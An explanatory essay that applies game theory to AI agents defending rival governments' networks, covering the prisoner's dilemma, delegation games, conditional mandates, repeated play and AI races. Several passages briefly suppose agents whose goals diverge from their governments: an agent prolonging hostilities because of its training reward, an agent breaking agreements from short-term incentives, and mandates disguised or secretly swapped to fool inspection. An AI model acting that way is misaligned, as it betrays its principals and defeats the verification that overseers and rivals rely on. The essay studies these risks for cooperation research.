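# Cooperation and rivalry between AI systems that serve rival governments

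## The situation and the basic ideas of game theory it needs

An AI system that acts for one government may have to deal with one that acts for a rival government. How two such systems would treat each other, and how they should, are questions for game theory, the mathematical study of decisions in which each side's result depends on both sides' choices.

Suppose two rival governments, A and B, each run an AI system to manage their cyber defence. Each system watches its own country's networks and repairs weak points, and in doing so it also finds weak points in the rival's networks. It can leave these alone or use them to plant hidden access for later. It also learns things the other side would want to know, for instance that a self-spreading program has escaped and is moving towards hospitals in both countries. It can warn the other side or stay silent.

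The case is invented, but parts of it are close to practice. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that companies such as Palantir have already developed military planning tools that run on large language models. The United States and China are also considering warnings about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two countries would begin talks by November. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo thinks one likely reason to send a notification would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. He expects technical staff to run the channel, which would mean that people decide whether to send a warning. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US, China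 Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that by November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was describing a direct line for prompt warnings about serious incidents.

### Principals, agents and rationality

In the invented case, each government is a principal, the party for whom someone else acts. Each AI system is an agent that chooses actions on its principal's behalf. Its mandate is what the principal has authorised it to do, agree to and disclose. A's system might have a mandate to repair A's networks and watch B's, but not to promise B anything.

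An agent is rational if it chooses whatever maximises expected utility given its beliefs. Utility is a number that records how strongly someone prefers an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A rational agent's goals need not be wise or kind, and it may maximise its own utility or someone else's. We assume for now that each agent maximises its own government's utility, although real agents may have goals that differ from their government's.

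### The payoff table

The table below gives each government's utility for each pair of choices, with A's first and B's second. The numbers are illustrations rather than estimates.

| | B restrains | B presses |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A presses** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both sides restrain themselves, both keep secure networks. If only one side presses, it gains secret access and loses nothing, while its rival is exposed. If both press, each gains some leverage over the other, but both have compromised systems.

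If the two agents choose once, at the same time, and cannot make binding commitments, A's agent does better by pressing, whatever it believes about B. If B restrains, A gets 5 by pressing and 3 by restraining. If B presses, A gets 1 by pressing and 0 by restraining. If A's agent thinks B will restrain with probability p, pressing has an expected utility of 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, and restraining has 3p. The difference, 1 + p, is always positive. The same holds for B.

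A Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Mutual pressing is the only equilibrium here, because a side that switched to restraint would fall from 1 to 0. Under mutual restraint, either side could move from 3 to 5 by pressing. If only one side presses, the other could move from 0 to 1 by pressing too.

An outcome is efficient when no other outcome is better for one player and worse for none. Mutual pressing is inefficient because mutual restraint gives each side 3 instead of 1. The other three outcomes are efficient, including the two in which one side takes everything. In those two, any change that helped the exposed side would leave the other worse off. Efficiency is therefore a weak standard that even a grossly unfair outcome can meet.

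A game with these payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma. Credit for it usually goes to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two of the mathematicians the RAND Corporation recruited after the Second World War to think about military strategy (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997). Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does, though both would serve less time if both kept silent. A player needs to know only its own payoffs to work out which choice is better for it. Better intelligence about the rival's plans would not by itself get A and B out of the dilemma, because an agent that was certain its rival would show restraint would still press.

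Warnings can have the same structure. Suppose the side that receives a warning gains b and the sender loses c, perhaps because the warning reveals what its sensors can detect, and b is larger than c. If both sides warn, each gets b − c, and if neither does, each gets 0. If only one warns, it gets −c and the other gets b. Each side does better by staying silent whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both warned than if neither did. The escaped program may be different, because A may gain more than c from its own warning if that helps B to stop the program before it reaches A's hospitals. A's agent should then send the warning even if B never sends one in return.

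### Three other games

Small changes to the payoffs produce quite different situations. The next table, whose numbers are also illustrative, lists one government's payoffs. The games are symmetric, so the other government faces the same payoffs.

| Game | Both restrain | Presses alone | Restrains alone | Both press | Equilibria in which each side picks one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Both press |
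| Stag hunt | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Both restrain, or both press |
| Chicken | 3 | 5 | 0 | −1 | One presses and the other restrains |
| Constant-sum game | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 | Both press |

The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. In this game, pressing alone yields less than mutual restraint, so neither side wants to exploit the other. But each side needs to trust the other enough to hold back, and with these numbers restraint is the better choice if an agent thinks the other will show restraint with a probability above one half. Talk can be enough to build that trust. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that a hunter who announces "stag" and is believed does best by hunting stag.

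In the game of chicken, two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If both press, both now get their worst outcome, and the dispute is over who yields. Talk helps less, because a driver who hears "I will not swerve" can pretend not to have heard. If one side visibly binds itself to pressing, its rival's best reply is to yield.

The constant-sum row comes from the first table if each government cares only about its lead, so that its utility is its own payoff minus its rival's. Whatever one side gains the other loses, so every outcome is efficient and the two sides have nothing to gain by cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues note that very few of the 144 distinct games with two players, two actions each and strictly ranked outcomes are of this kind. That count does not show how often rival governments see their situation this way, because their situation is not drawn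 at random from those games.

### Which game the governments are in

Which of these structures holds between two governments depends on what each actually stands to gain and lose, and writers on AI rivalry disagree about the answer. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, each side's security equals its own capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times the rival's capability, so a side that pauses alone loses security. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that states are rational, put survival first and believe superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma,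 close to the stag hunt, because racing raises the risk of war and of losing control of the technology.

Much of the disagreement is about how much harm losing control would do. The security formula in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* has no term for this harm. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, adds one. In its model, two states choose whether to race to superintelligence or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth less (0 if the winner takes everything), and if the system is uncontrolled, both sides lose C. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control.

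Their formulas give two thresholds for C when the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and uncertainty about the technology is low (σ = 0.1 in the model). If C is below about 1.6, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, a state does best to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races, as in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, pausing is better whatever the rival does. The same two states can therefore face any of these three situations, depending on how bad they think a loss of control would be. When one state is well ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up.

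The exact thresholds deserve little weight because Roussel and colleagues take the 15 per cent from surveys of experts, let the states choose only once, and model the building of superintelligence rather than cyber defence. The dependence on C is more robust. States also act on their beliefs about these quantities, and those beliefs may be wrong. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the model, the pull towards racing is strongest when the states are nearly level.

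A's and B's cyber agents would likewise need to know how much planted access is worth, how badly mutual intrusion would damage networks that both countries rely on, and whether either government would accept a loss of its own to widen its lead.

### Why rational agents end up in costly conflict

The prisoner's dilemma shows one way in which rational players reach a result that both dislike. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton sets out to list all the ways in which rational agents, including artificial general intelligences (AGIs), could end up in costly conflict. Clifton defines rational agents as those that maximise expected utility, and costly conflict as an inefficient outcome, one to which every player involved prefers some other outcome. The list extends the political scientist James Fearon's account of why states go to war and has three main causes.

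One is undisclosed private information, which is what one side knows about its strength, costs or intentions and the other does not. A's agent may think it likely that B's defences are weak and that B will give way under pressure. Pressing B can then be worth the risk in expectation, even though it leads to a damaging exchange if B turns out to be strong. If A knew B's strength, the two could settle. But B may have reason not to disclose it, because proof of its strength could also reveal how its defences work.

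Rivals may also fail to cooperate because they cannot make credible commitments. Both players in the prisoner's dilemma would sign a binding contract to cooperate if they could. The same problem can lead to a preventive attack. If A expects B to become much stronger soon, and B cannot credibly promise not to exploit that strength, attacking now may be A's best option.

The last is miscoordination, in which agents may miss a peaceful equilibrium because each misjudges what the other will do. In the game of chicken above, an agent expects to do better by pressing if it thinks the probability that its rival will yield is above one third. If two agents each put that probability at 40 per cent, both will press and both will get −1. A serious form of miscoordination occurs when the two sides make incompatible commitments, each binding itself to punish any settlement except the one it prefers. Clifton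 warns that a greater ability to make commitments, which would solve the prisoner's dilemma, could make such clashes more likely.

Clifton believes the full list is exhaustive apart from "a few implausible edge cases", and gives an informal argument for this. A conditional commitment is a binding promise to act in a certain way if the other side is bound in a stated way. If players have no private information, can make conditional commitments, and can settle matters by a joint lottery, then by a known theorem any efficient outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone can be reached in equilibrium. A game with only inefficient equilibria must therefore involve private information, a lack of commitment, or a prize that the players cannot divide or allocate by lottery. If a game does have an efficient equilibrium, the players may still miss it because they settle on a worse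 one, like two hunters who both chase hares, or because they miscoordinate. The remaining possibility, which Clifton thinks implausible, is that a player refuses to cooperate for fear that the other punishes cooperators.

The argument covers only rational agents. An agent that miscalculates can start a fight for which none of these causes is responsible.

Clifton treats separately the case in which conflict is not costly to one of the players, so that no outcome is better for all of them than conflict. Examples are a purely spiteful agent, which tries to minimise its rival's utility, and an agent that would rather punish its rival for ever than accept a settlement it dislikes. Neither better information nor firmer commitments would persuade such an agent to settle. Clifton thinks these extremes are unlikely. Milder versions matter more, because the more a player values its rival's losses,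 the fewer settlements it prefers to fighting, and the more easily any of the three main causes can lead to conflict. In the limiting case, where two governments care only about their lead over each other, the game is constant-sum.

### Three meanings of "should"

The question of what A's agent should do has at least three answers, because "should" can refer to different goals.

It may mean what best serves the agent's own goals. An agent that was rewarded in training for every intrusion it blocked might have reason to let hostilities continue.

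It may mean what best serves the principal. In the payoff table, that is pressing, as long as the agent can only pick a row. But government A gets 3 from mutual restraint and only 1 from mutual pressing, so it would gain from an agent that could make a binding deal with B's agent, if such deals were possible.

Or it may mean what is best for everyone affected, including both governments, their citizens and third countries that use the same software. Dafoe and colleagues call this the planner perspective, in contrast to the individual perspective of a single player. Mutual restraint is the natural choice from the planner perspective. The lopsided outcomes are also efficient, but mutual restraint has the highest total payoff, at 6 compared with 5 for a lopsided outcome and 2 for mutual pressing. Adding the payoffs makes sense only if a unit of utility counts the same for both governments, and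 the total leaves out the third countries, which do not appear in the table.

Much work on AI safety aims to align an agent's goals with its principal's. Success would make the first two answers the same but would not change the third. Hammond and colleagues argue more generally that aligning agents with different actors does not prevent conflict if the actors' own interests diverge. If two perfectly loyal agents each chose once and could not make binding commitments, A and B would still get a payoff of 1 each.

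## What changes when an agent plays for a government

So far, the numbers in the payoff table have represented both what the two governments get and what their AI systems try to maximise. If an agent's goals differ from its government's, each outcome needs a second pair of numbers for the agents.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) provides a model for this. In a delegation game, each principal has exactly one agent, which chooses all the actions on its behalf. An agent's preferences may differ from its principal's, and the outcome affects both. The paper's running example is self-driving cars that choose routes for their passengers, but the definitions apply equally to A's and B's cyber agents.

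### Four measures and two gaps

Sourbut and colleagues distinguish control problems, in which an agent fails to act on its principal's preferences, from cooperation problems, in which agents fail to work well together. Either kind can come from the agents' goals or from their competence, which gives four measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match those of its own principal. Doubling every utility, or adding ten to each, leaves the preferences unchanged, so the measure puts the agent's and the principal's utilities on a common scale before taking the distance d between them. Alignment is 1 − d/2, which is 1 when the two have the same preferences and 0 when their preferences are exactly opposed.

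Individual capability is how well an agent pursues its own goals, whatever they are, given what the other agent does. It is measured on a linear scale from 0, for the agent's worst available reply, to 1, for its best. In the payoff table, a faithful agent that restrained itself by mistake one time in five would score 0.8.

Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are. The formula compares each agent's preferences with those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the agents' joint welfare. With the scale and distance that Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments, two faithful agents score about 0.08 in the payoff table, 0.26 in chicken, 0.37 in the stag hunt and exactly 0 in the constant-sum game.

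Collective capability measures how far the agents get beyond the worst result they could reach by each acting alone. If both are individually competent, they score 0 when their average payoff is no better than in the worst equilibrium and 1 when it is the best available. In the payoff table, average payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 give scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. The score does not depend on whether the agents got there through promises, talk or institutions.

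Welfare here means the governments' average payoff. Their maximal welfare, the highest average any outcome offers, is 3, which they get through mutual restraint. Their ideal welfare is the average they would get if each could have its favourite outcome at the same time. Each would most like to press alone, so ideal welfare is 5. The gap of 2 comes from a conflict of interest, and no agent can close it, however skilled.

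The principals' welfare regret is the difference between the highest welfare they could get and what they actually get. When both agents press, the principals get an average of 1 out of a possible 3, so the regret is 2. Better cooperation could remove this loss.

### Why loyal and competent agents are not enough

Sourbut and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma to prove that agents with perfect individual alignment and perfect individual capability can still lose their principals almost everything at stake. Suppose pressing alone still gets 5 and restraint alone still gets 0, but mutual restraint now gives each side 4.95 and mutual pressing gives each 0.05. Both agents still press. The regret is 4.9, or 98 per cent of the range from 0 to 5, compared with 40 per cent in the original table. Moving the payoff for mutual restraint closer to 5 and the payoff for mutual pressing closer to 0 would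 bring the regret arbitrarily close to 100 per cent.

Agents with similar preferences can fail just as badly. The paper shows this with the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name an amount. The lower amount sets the payment for both, and the player who named it gets a small bonus. Both players mainly want the lower amount to be high, so their preferences are nearly the same. But each gains by naming an amount one step below the other's, and in the only equilibrium both name the lowest possible amount. As the number of possible amounts grows, collective alignment approaches 1 and the regret approaches the whole range.

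The paper's main theorem puts an upper limit on the principals' regret. Let M be the agents' maximal welfare, E their welfare in the worst equilibrium, and F their welfare in the worst result that their individual mistakes allow. CC is their collective capability. Then:

regret ≤ D + r × [(E − F) + (1 − CC) × (M − E)] + Q

D is the loss from misalignment between agents and principals, and is zero if every agent is perfectly aligned. The factor r converts the agents' utility scale into the principals'. Q is a remainder that is zero if the same conversion fits every agent-principal pair, or if the agents all have the same preferences.

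For two faithful and competent agents in the payoff table, D and Q are zero, r is 1, E and F are both 1, and M is 3, so the limit is 2 × (1 − CC). With no collective capability, the limit is 2, which equals the regret when both agents press. With a collective capability of 0.5, it falls to 1. All the governments' loss in this case comes from the agents' failure to cooperate.

The remainder Q matters because agents can share their principals' preferences and still weigh those preferences wrongly against each other. Suppose A's agent has utilities twice as large as A's payoffs, while B's agent uses B's payoffs unchanged. Both agents are perfectly aligned, since doubling changes no preference. But the agents' average utility is 4.5 under mutual restraint and 5 if A presses alone. Agents that cooperated perfectly, meaning they maximised this average, would choose the second outcome, which gives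 A 5 and B nothing. That outcome is efficient, but the governments' average payoff is 2.5, compared with 3 under mutual restraint. The example also shows a weakness in the measure of collective capability when the principals are rivals, because a faithful agent of B would have no reason to agree to such an outcome.

Sourbut and colleagues tested the theory on randomly generated delegation games. In one experiment, they varied one measure at a time, held the other three at 0.9 and generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each at every step. The principals' average welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the theoretical limits were looser. They also simulated 100,000 games to examine the remainder Q, and found that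 if the agents' scales were uneven, principals could lose welfare even when the agents were perfectly aligned and had no regret of their own.

Random payoffs do not resemble those of any two particular governments, so these results support the mathematics but not any forecast. In an experiment more relevant to practice, the researchers tried to estimate the four measures from a limited sample of outcomes in 100 random games. Alignment proved much easier to estimate than capability, because the outcomes an observer sees may never show what the agents could have achieved.

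### Choosing an agent as a move in the game

The theorem takes the agents as given, but governments choose their agents, and a rival that sees the choice can respond to it. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, writing in 1956 and 1960. In the paper's example, a player commits to a strategy by handing the game to an agent with irreversible instructions to play it. Experiments reviewed in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggest that handing decisions to autonomous agents commits people in a similar way. In the 1980s John Vickers, Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and other economists applied the idea, known as strategic delegation, to firms whose owners hire managers to compete for them.

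A tough agent can get a player a better deal in bargaining. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which one player proposes either to keep 5 dollars and give the other 1, or to keep 1 and give the other 5. If the other player refuses, both get nothing. A receiver who decides in person will accept 1 dollar rather than nothing, so the proposer makes the low offer. But suppose the receiver visibly hires an agent who earns a fee only by refusing low offers or accepting high ones. The proposer then does better to make the high offer. This gets the receiver 4 dollars more, so hiring the agent is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

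A government can gain in the same way in the game of chicken, where each side gets −1 if both press. Suppose A appoints an agent that subtracts a fraction w of B's payoff from A's own. If B presses, this agent values pressing at −1 + w and restraint at −5w, so it presses whenever w is above one sixth. It also presses if B restrains. A faithful agent of B that sees this will yield, and A gets 5. But B can appoint the same kind of agent, and if both governments do so, each gets −1, so the contest over who yields is now between the governments as they choose their agents.

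In the original payoff table, A gains nothing by appointing an aggressive agent, because B's faithful agent presses no matter what A's agent does. A government benefits from appointing such an agent only if it makes the rival back down.

Users can produce the same effect without redesigning their software agents, by giving them false information. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study two firms that each tell a learning program their production costs and let it decide how much to produce. The price falls as the firms' total production rises. In one example, both firms have a true cost of 1/2 per unit, and if both report it, each earns 1/36. If one firm reports a cost of 3/8 instead, its program produces more, the rival's program cuts back, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. But the rival has the same incentive to lie. In the equilibrium between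 the users, both report a cost of 2/5 and each earns 1/50, less than if both had told the truth.

False reports can also leave both users better off than honesty would, as in another example from Kolumbus and Nisan. Their programs follow a fixed learning rule and never try to punish or reward each other, so a more sophisticated agent might not back down as these do. Even so, their result means that a government may have reason to mislead its own agent about what it wants, which makes it harder for others to infer the government's aims from the agent's behaviour.

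### Generous agents

A government could instead appoint an agent that cares to some extent about its rival. Suppose A's agent maximises A's payoff plus a times B's payoff, where a is zero for a faithful agent. In the original payoff table, its utilities are then:

| | B restrains | B presses |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent restrains** | 3 + 3a | 5a |
| **A's agent presses** | 5 | 1 + a |

A's agent prefers restraint once its weight a is above 1/4 if B presses, or above 2/3 if B restrains. An agent with a weight above 2/3 therefore shows restraint whatever B does. At exactly 2/3, restraint is never worse than pressing.

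If both governments appoint such agents, each gets 3. These agents are not very faithful. With a at 2/3, the formula Sourbut and colleagues used in their experiments gives an individual alignment of about 0.64. Yet both governments do better with them than with perfectly faithful agents. This is consistent with the theorem, which sets an upper limit on the regret but does not predict its size.

But if A's agent is generous and B keeps a faithful one, B's agent presses, and B gets 5 while A gets 0. Each government gets 3 if both choose generous agents, 5 if only its own agent is faithful, 0 if only its own is generous, and 1 if both are faithful. The governments therefore face the same prisoner's dilemma in choosing agents as the agents face in choosing moves. Giving B's payoff a smaller weight does not help A against a faithful rival. If the weight is above 1/4, A's agent still restrains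 itself and A gets 0, and if it is lower, the agent presses as a faithful one would.

A needs an agent that restrains itself if B's does and presses if B's presses. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, Salahshour and Couzin (2025) work out when a fixed weight on the other side's payoff can produce this behaviour. With the other payoffs as they are here, the payoff for mutual restraint has to be more than 4. If it were 4.5, any weight between 1/9 and 1/4 would work. At 3, no weight does. They also simulated populations of 10,000 agents whose weights evolved. When the payoff for mutual restraint was below 4, agents that always defected took over. Above 4, cooperation emerged, though the shares of cooperators, conditional cooperators and defectors rose and fell in cycles. These results assume that agents know each other's weights.

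Unconditional restraint may still be worth the risk if the rival government might also want mutual restraint. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, study people who choose between an AI that can only cooperate and one that can also defect. Some of the people are selfish, while others get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation, and nobody can tell which kind they are facing. Suppose A values mutual restraint at 6 instead of the 3 in the payoff table, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B does too. Without a constrained AI, the two would press even if both had this preference, because each would hold back only if it thought the other at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If A visibly adopts an AI that cannot press, a like-minded B will respond with restraint, and A's expected utility is 0.3 × 6, or 1.8, instead of 1.

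A selfish B, however, will still exploit A. In Ao and Wu's model, this gives selfish people an advantage, so they become more common over time and demand for the constrained AI eventually disappears. That long-run result does not apply directly to two governments, because they are not an evolving population. One of the paper's remedies is to let users refuse to deal with anyone who has an unconstrained AI, which allows an equilibrium in which nobody exploits those users. This remedy is also hard to apply here, because A and B cannot refuse to deal with each other in this way when each can reach the other's networks without the other's consent.

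### A mandate that depends on the rival's mandate

A's government can write the condition into the mandate itself. A conditional agent, as the term is used here, restrains itself only if it can see that the rival's agent has a mandate of the same kind, and otherwise presses. The governments' payoffs from each pair of appointments are then:

| | B appoints faithful | B appoints generous | B appoints conditional |
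|---|---|---|---|
| **A appoints faithful** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A appoints generous** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A appoints conditional** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Whatever agent B appoints, A does at least as well with a conditional agent as with a faithful or generous one, and strictly better if B's agent is also conditional. Two conditional agents form an equilibrium in which each government gets 3. Two faithful agents are also an equilibrium, because if only one government switched to a conditional agent, it would still get 1. That government would lose nothing by switching first, however, whereas it would risk getting 0 if it were the first to appoint a generous agent.

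This is a kind of conditional commitment, and programs that can read each other's code could make it automatically. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) proves more generally that when agents' contracts are common knowledge, efficient outcomes of the original game can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the delegation game, meaning one that does not rest on threats nobody would carry out. In the payoff table, mutual restraint could become such an equilibrium, but the lopsided outcomes could not, because the exposed government could always secure 1 by appointing an agent that presses.

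### Can the rival see the mandate?

If B cannot see the mandate of A's agent, changing that mandate does not affect what B's agent does. A then does best to tell its agent to press, and B can work this out. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) shows that unobservable contracts generally leave the Nash equilibrium outcomes the same as without agents, provided everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems between principal and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. When those conditions fail, terms that a principal adopts only to manage its agent can also commit the agent towards outsiders. For example, if A banned intrusions purely because it feared its agent might malfunction, the ban could also act as a commitment towards B, provided B had good grounds to believe that A would impose it anyway.

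Koçkesen and Ok find another exception. Suppose the proposer in their bargaining example can see that the other player has hired an agent but can't see the contract. The proposer may reason that nobody would pay for an agent who simply accepted the low offer, so the agent must be tough. Hiring an agent then has some of the effect of a visible contract, although the two economists need further assumptions about the proposer's beliefs to rule out other equilibria. The inference is weak for cyber defence, where speed is an obvious reason for governments to use AI agents, so B learns little about the mandate of A's agent from the fact that A has one.

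The conditional agent therefore needs a way to inspect its rival's mandate, but the inspection need not be perfect. Suppose B disguises a faithful agent as a conditional one, and A's agent fails to detect the disguise with probability e. B then gets 5 with probability e and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4e on average. With an honest conditional agent, B gets 3, assuming that A's agent always recognises it. The disguise is therefore better for B only if e is above one half. Inspection must be more reliable when B could gain more by pressing alone. If pressing alone gave B 21 instead of 5, the disguise would be better whenever e was above one in ten.

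Current standards for AI agents do not certify limits on an agent's behaviour. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, which Ao and Wu cite, an agent publishes an "Agent Card" with its identity, provider, version, capabilities and security requirements. A published mandate would not be enough by itself either, because an AI system's behaviour depends on its training as well as its instructions, and an agent that is poorly aligned with its government may not follow the mandate.

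### Can a government change the mandate in secret?

Even a thorough inspection of A's mandate gives B little assurance if A can replace the mandate afterwards. If B holds back and A secretly switches to a pressing agent, A gets 5 instead of 3. B can foresee this and will press from the start. As with a disguise, if B has probability 1 − s of noticing the switch in time to respond, A expects 1 + 4s from switching, which is more than 3 when s is above one half.

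Contracts can keep their strategic value when they are revised openly. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* examines two competing firms whose owners can revise their managers' contracts in view of each other before the contracts become common knowledge and the managers start to compete. The owners can use these contracts to reach many more outcomes, including the one with the highest joint profit. Governments could likewise revise their agents' mandates openly until both were satisfied. Changes are dangerous when the rival can't see them, or when its agent has already acted on the old mandate. Koçkesen and Ok rule out such changes by assumption and limit their conclusions to cases where renegotiation is costly or restricted.

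A constraint can still be useful if it occasionally fails. In one version of Ao and Wu's model, the constrained AI sometimes leaves its user free to defect. If this happens rarely enough, others who are willing to cooperate still respond well to the constraint, and the AI becomes more attractive to its user, who still benefits from looking committed but can sometimes defect. A government would have the same reason to prefer a mandate with a small loophole, so an inspector would have to look for loopholes as well as outright fakes.

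This is harder with software than with a human envoy. A government can copy an agent, show one copy to inspectors and run another, or update the system minutes after an inspection ends. Restraint in cyberspace also has to last for months, while planting hidden access may take very little time. A single inspection before the agents start work would leave most of that period uncovered, so B's agent would need continuing evidence that A is still using the same agent.

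## Cooperation and rivalry in repeated dealings

A's and B's agents will meet repeatedly in the same networks, so each can respond later to what the other does now. How much difference this makes depends on the discount factor δ, the weight a government gives to a payoff in the next period compared with the same payoff today. It reflects impatience and the chance that the dealings will end. If a government values next period's payoff at 95 per cent of today's and sees a 5 per cent chance that there will be no next period, its δ is about 0.9.

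Suppose each agent restrains itself until either side presses, and from then on presses for ever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger strategy. Keeping to it gives a government 3 in every period, a discounted total of 3/(1 − δ). Breaking it gives 5 once and 1 in every later period, a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ turns them into averages per period, and restraint is at least as good as a breach when

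3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5.

The threat is credible because an agent that expects its rival to press does best by pressing too. A harsher threat would not lower the threshold, because a side that presses always gets at least 1.

Hidden access may go unnoticed for some time. If B discovers the breach only after two periods, A collects 5 twice before the punishment starts. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ²) + δ², so δ² must be at least 0.5, which means δ must be at least about 0.71. With a lag of k periods, δᵏ must be at least 0.5. A government with a δ of 0.9 would still refrain from a breach if detection took six periods, but not if it took seven.

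These thresholds apply to the discount factor the agent acts on. An agent whose training rewarded only quick results might break an arrangement its government wanted to keep. Hammond and colleagues list greater concern for future rewards among the dispositions that have increased cooperation in simulated dilemmas.

### The folk theorem

The general result behind this calculation is the folk theorem, which game theorists knew informally before anyone published a proof. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a strong version of it. The theorem covers any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than the lowest payoff its opponent can hold it to. If two players repeat the game forever and are patient enough, some subgame perfect equilibrium gives them those averages. In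 the payoff table, the lowest payoff B can hold A to is 1, so the theorem covers mutual restraint, which gives 3.

Temporary punishment can deter a breach. In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof, both players respond to a breach by punishing each other for a fixed number of periods, then return to the original arrangement. A breach during the punishment restarts it. With a δ of 0.9, two periods of mutual pressing are enough for A and B. A player who breaches gains 2 immediately but loses 2 in each punishment period. The present value of those losses is 1.8 + 1.62, or 3.42, which exceeds the gain. With only one punishment period, the loss would be 1.8 and the breach would be worthwhile.

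The theorem assumes that the players know each other's payoffs and can see each other's past actions. With three or more players, it also assumes that the others can reward or punish each player separately. Fudenberg and Maskin show that it can fail in a game where three players always receive identical payoffs.

Nobody knows when the dealings will end, which also helps sustain restraint. If A and B both knew which period was the last, both would press in it, whatever had happened before. Restraint in the period before it would then earn no reward, so both would press in that period too, and so on back to the first.

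A little doubt about the rival can stop this unravelling. Fudenberg and Maskin suppose that each player might, with a small probability, be of a type that always follows the trigger strategy, even when that is against its interest. Suppose that probability is 5 per cent and payoffs are added up without discounting. With n periods left, a breach brings A at most 5 + (n − 1). Restraint brings it 3n if B is the committed type and at least n − 1 if B is not. On average, restraint is better once n is 50 or more, so two ordinary agents would show restraint until about 50 periods before the end. A government could create such doubt by giving its agent a mandate that might be binding.

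### When a breach can win a lasting lead

Permanent punishment is possible only if the victim can still punish after a breach. In a technology race, a breach may give one side a lasting lead, large enough that the other side can no longer punish it. A might gain such a lead over B through a stolen model or a secret training run.

Let w be the probability that a breach produces a lasting lead, which is worth 5 to A in every later period. If it fails, B punishes and A gets 1 in every later period. After the breach, A's expected payoff per period is then 5w + (1 − w), or 1 + 4w. Restraint is at least as good as the breach when

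3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ(1 + 4w).

Rearranging gives 4δ(1 − w) ≥ 2, and therefore

w ≤ 1 − 1/(2δ).

With a δ of 0.9, restraint holds only if w is at most 4/9. As δ approaches 1, the limit rises only towards 1/2, because a perfectly patient government ignores the one-off gain of 2 but gives full weight to the lead, which lasts as long as the punishment would. If B also takes two periods to notice the breach, the limit at a δ of 0.9 falls to about 0.38, even if the extra time does not make a lead more likely.

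The result assumes that a breach has only one chance to produce a lead and that a side that keeps the agreement never falls behind. It also depends on how much a lead is worth. If a lead were worth 9 per period instead of 5, even perfectly patient governments could sustain restraint only for w up to 1/4.

The consequences of a failed breach also matter. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an AI agreement in which the first breach starts a race that either side may win. It puts the first defector's chance of winning at close to 0.5 if the other side notices quickly. If losing that race left A with 0 forever, rather than the 1 from mutual pressing, the limit for perfectly patient governments would be 3/5, and a w of 0.5 would be compatible with restraint.

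The calculation so far assumes that racing carries no danger for both sides at once. Suppose instead that a breach leads to a race that ends in disaster with probability q, leaving both governments with a payoff of 0 for ever. For perfectly patient governments, restraint then requires 3 ≥ (1 − q)(1 + 4w). If q is 0.2, w can be as high as about 0.69. If q is 0.4, even a certain lead is not worth a breach. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that, once the leading nations understand the risks of racing, their overall incentives favour cooperation. In this calculation, that holds only if they believe q is large enough, given their value of w.

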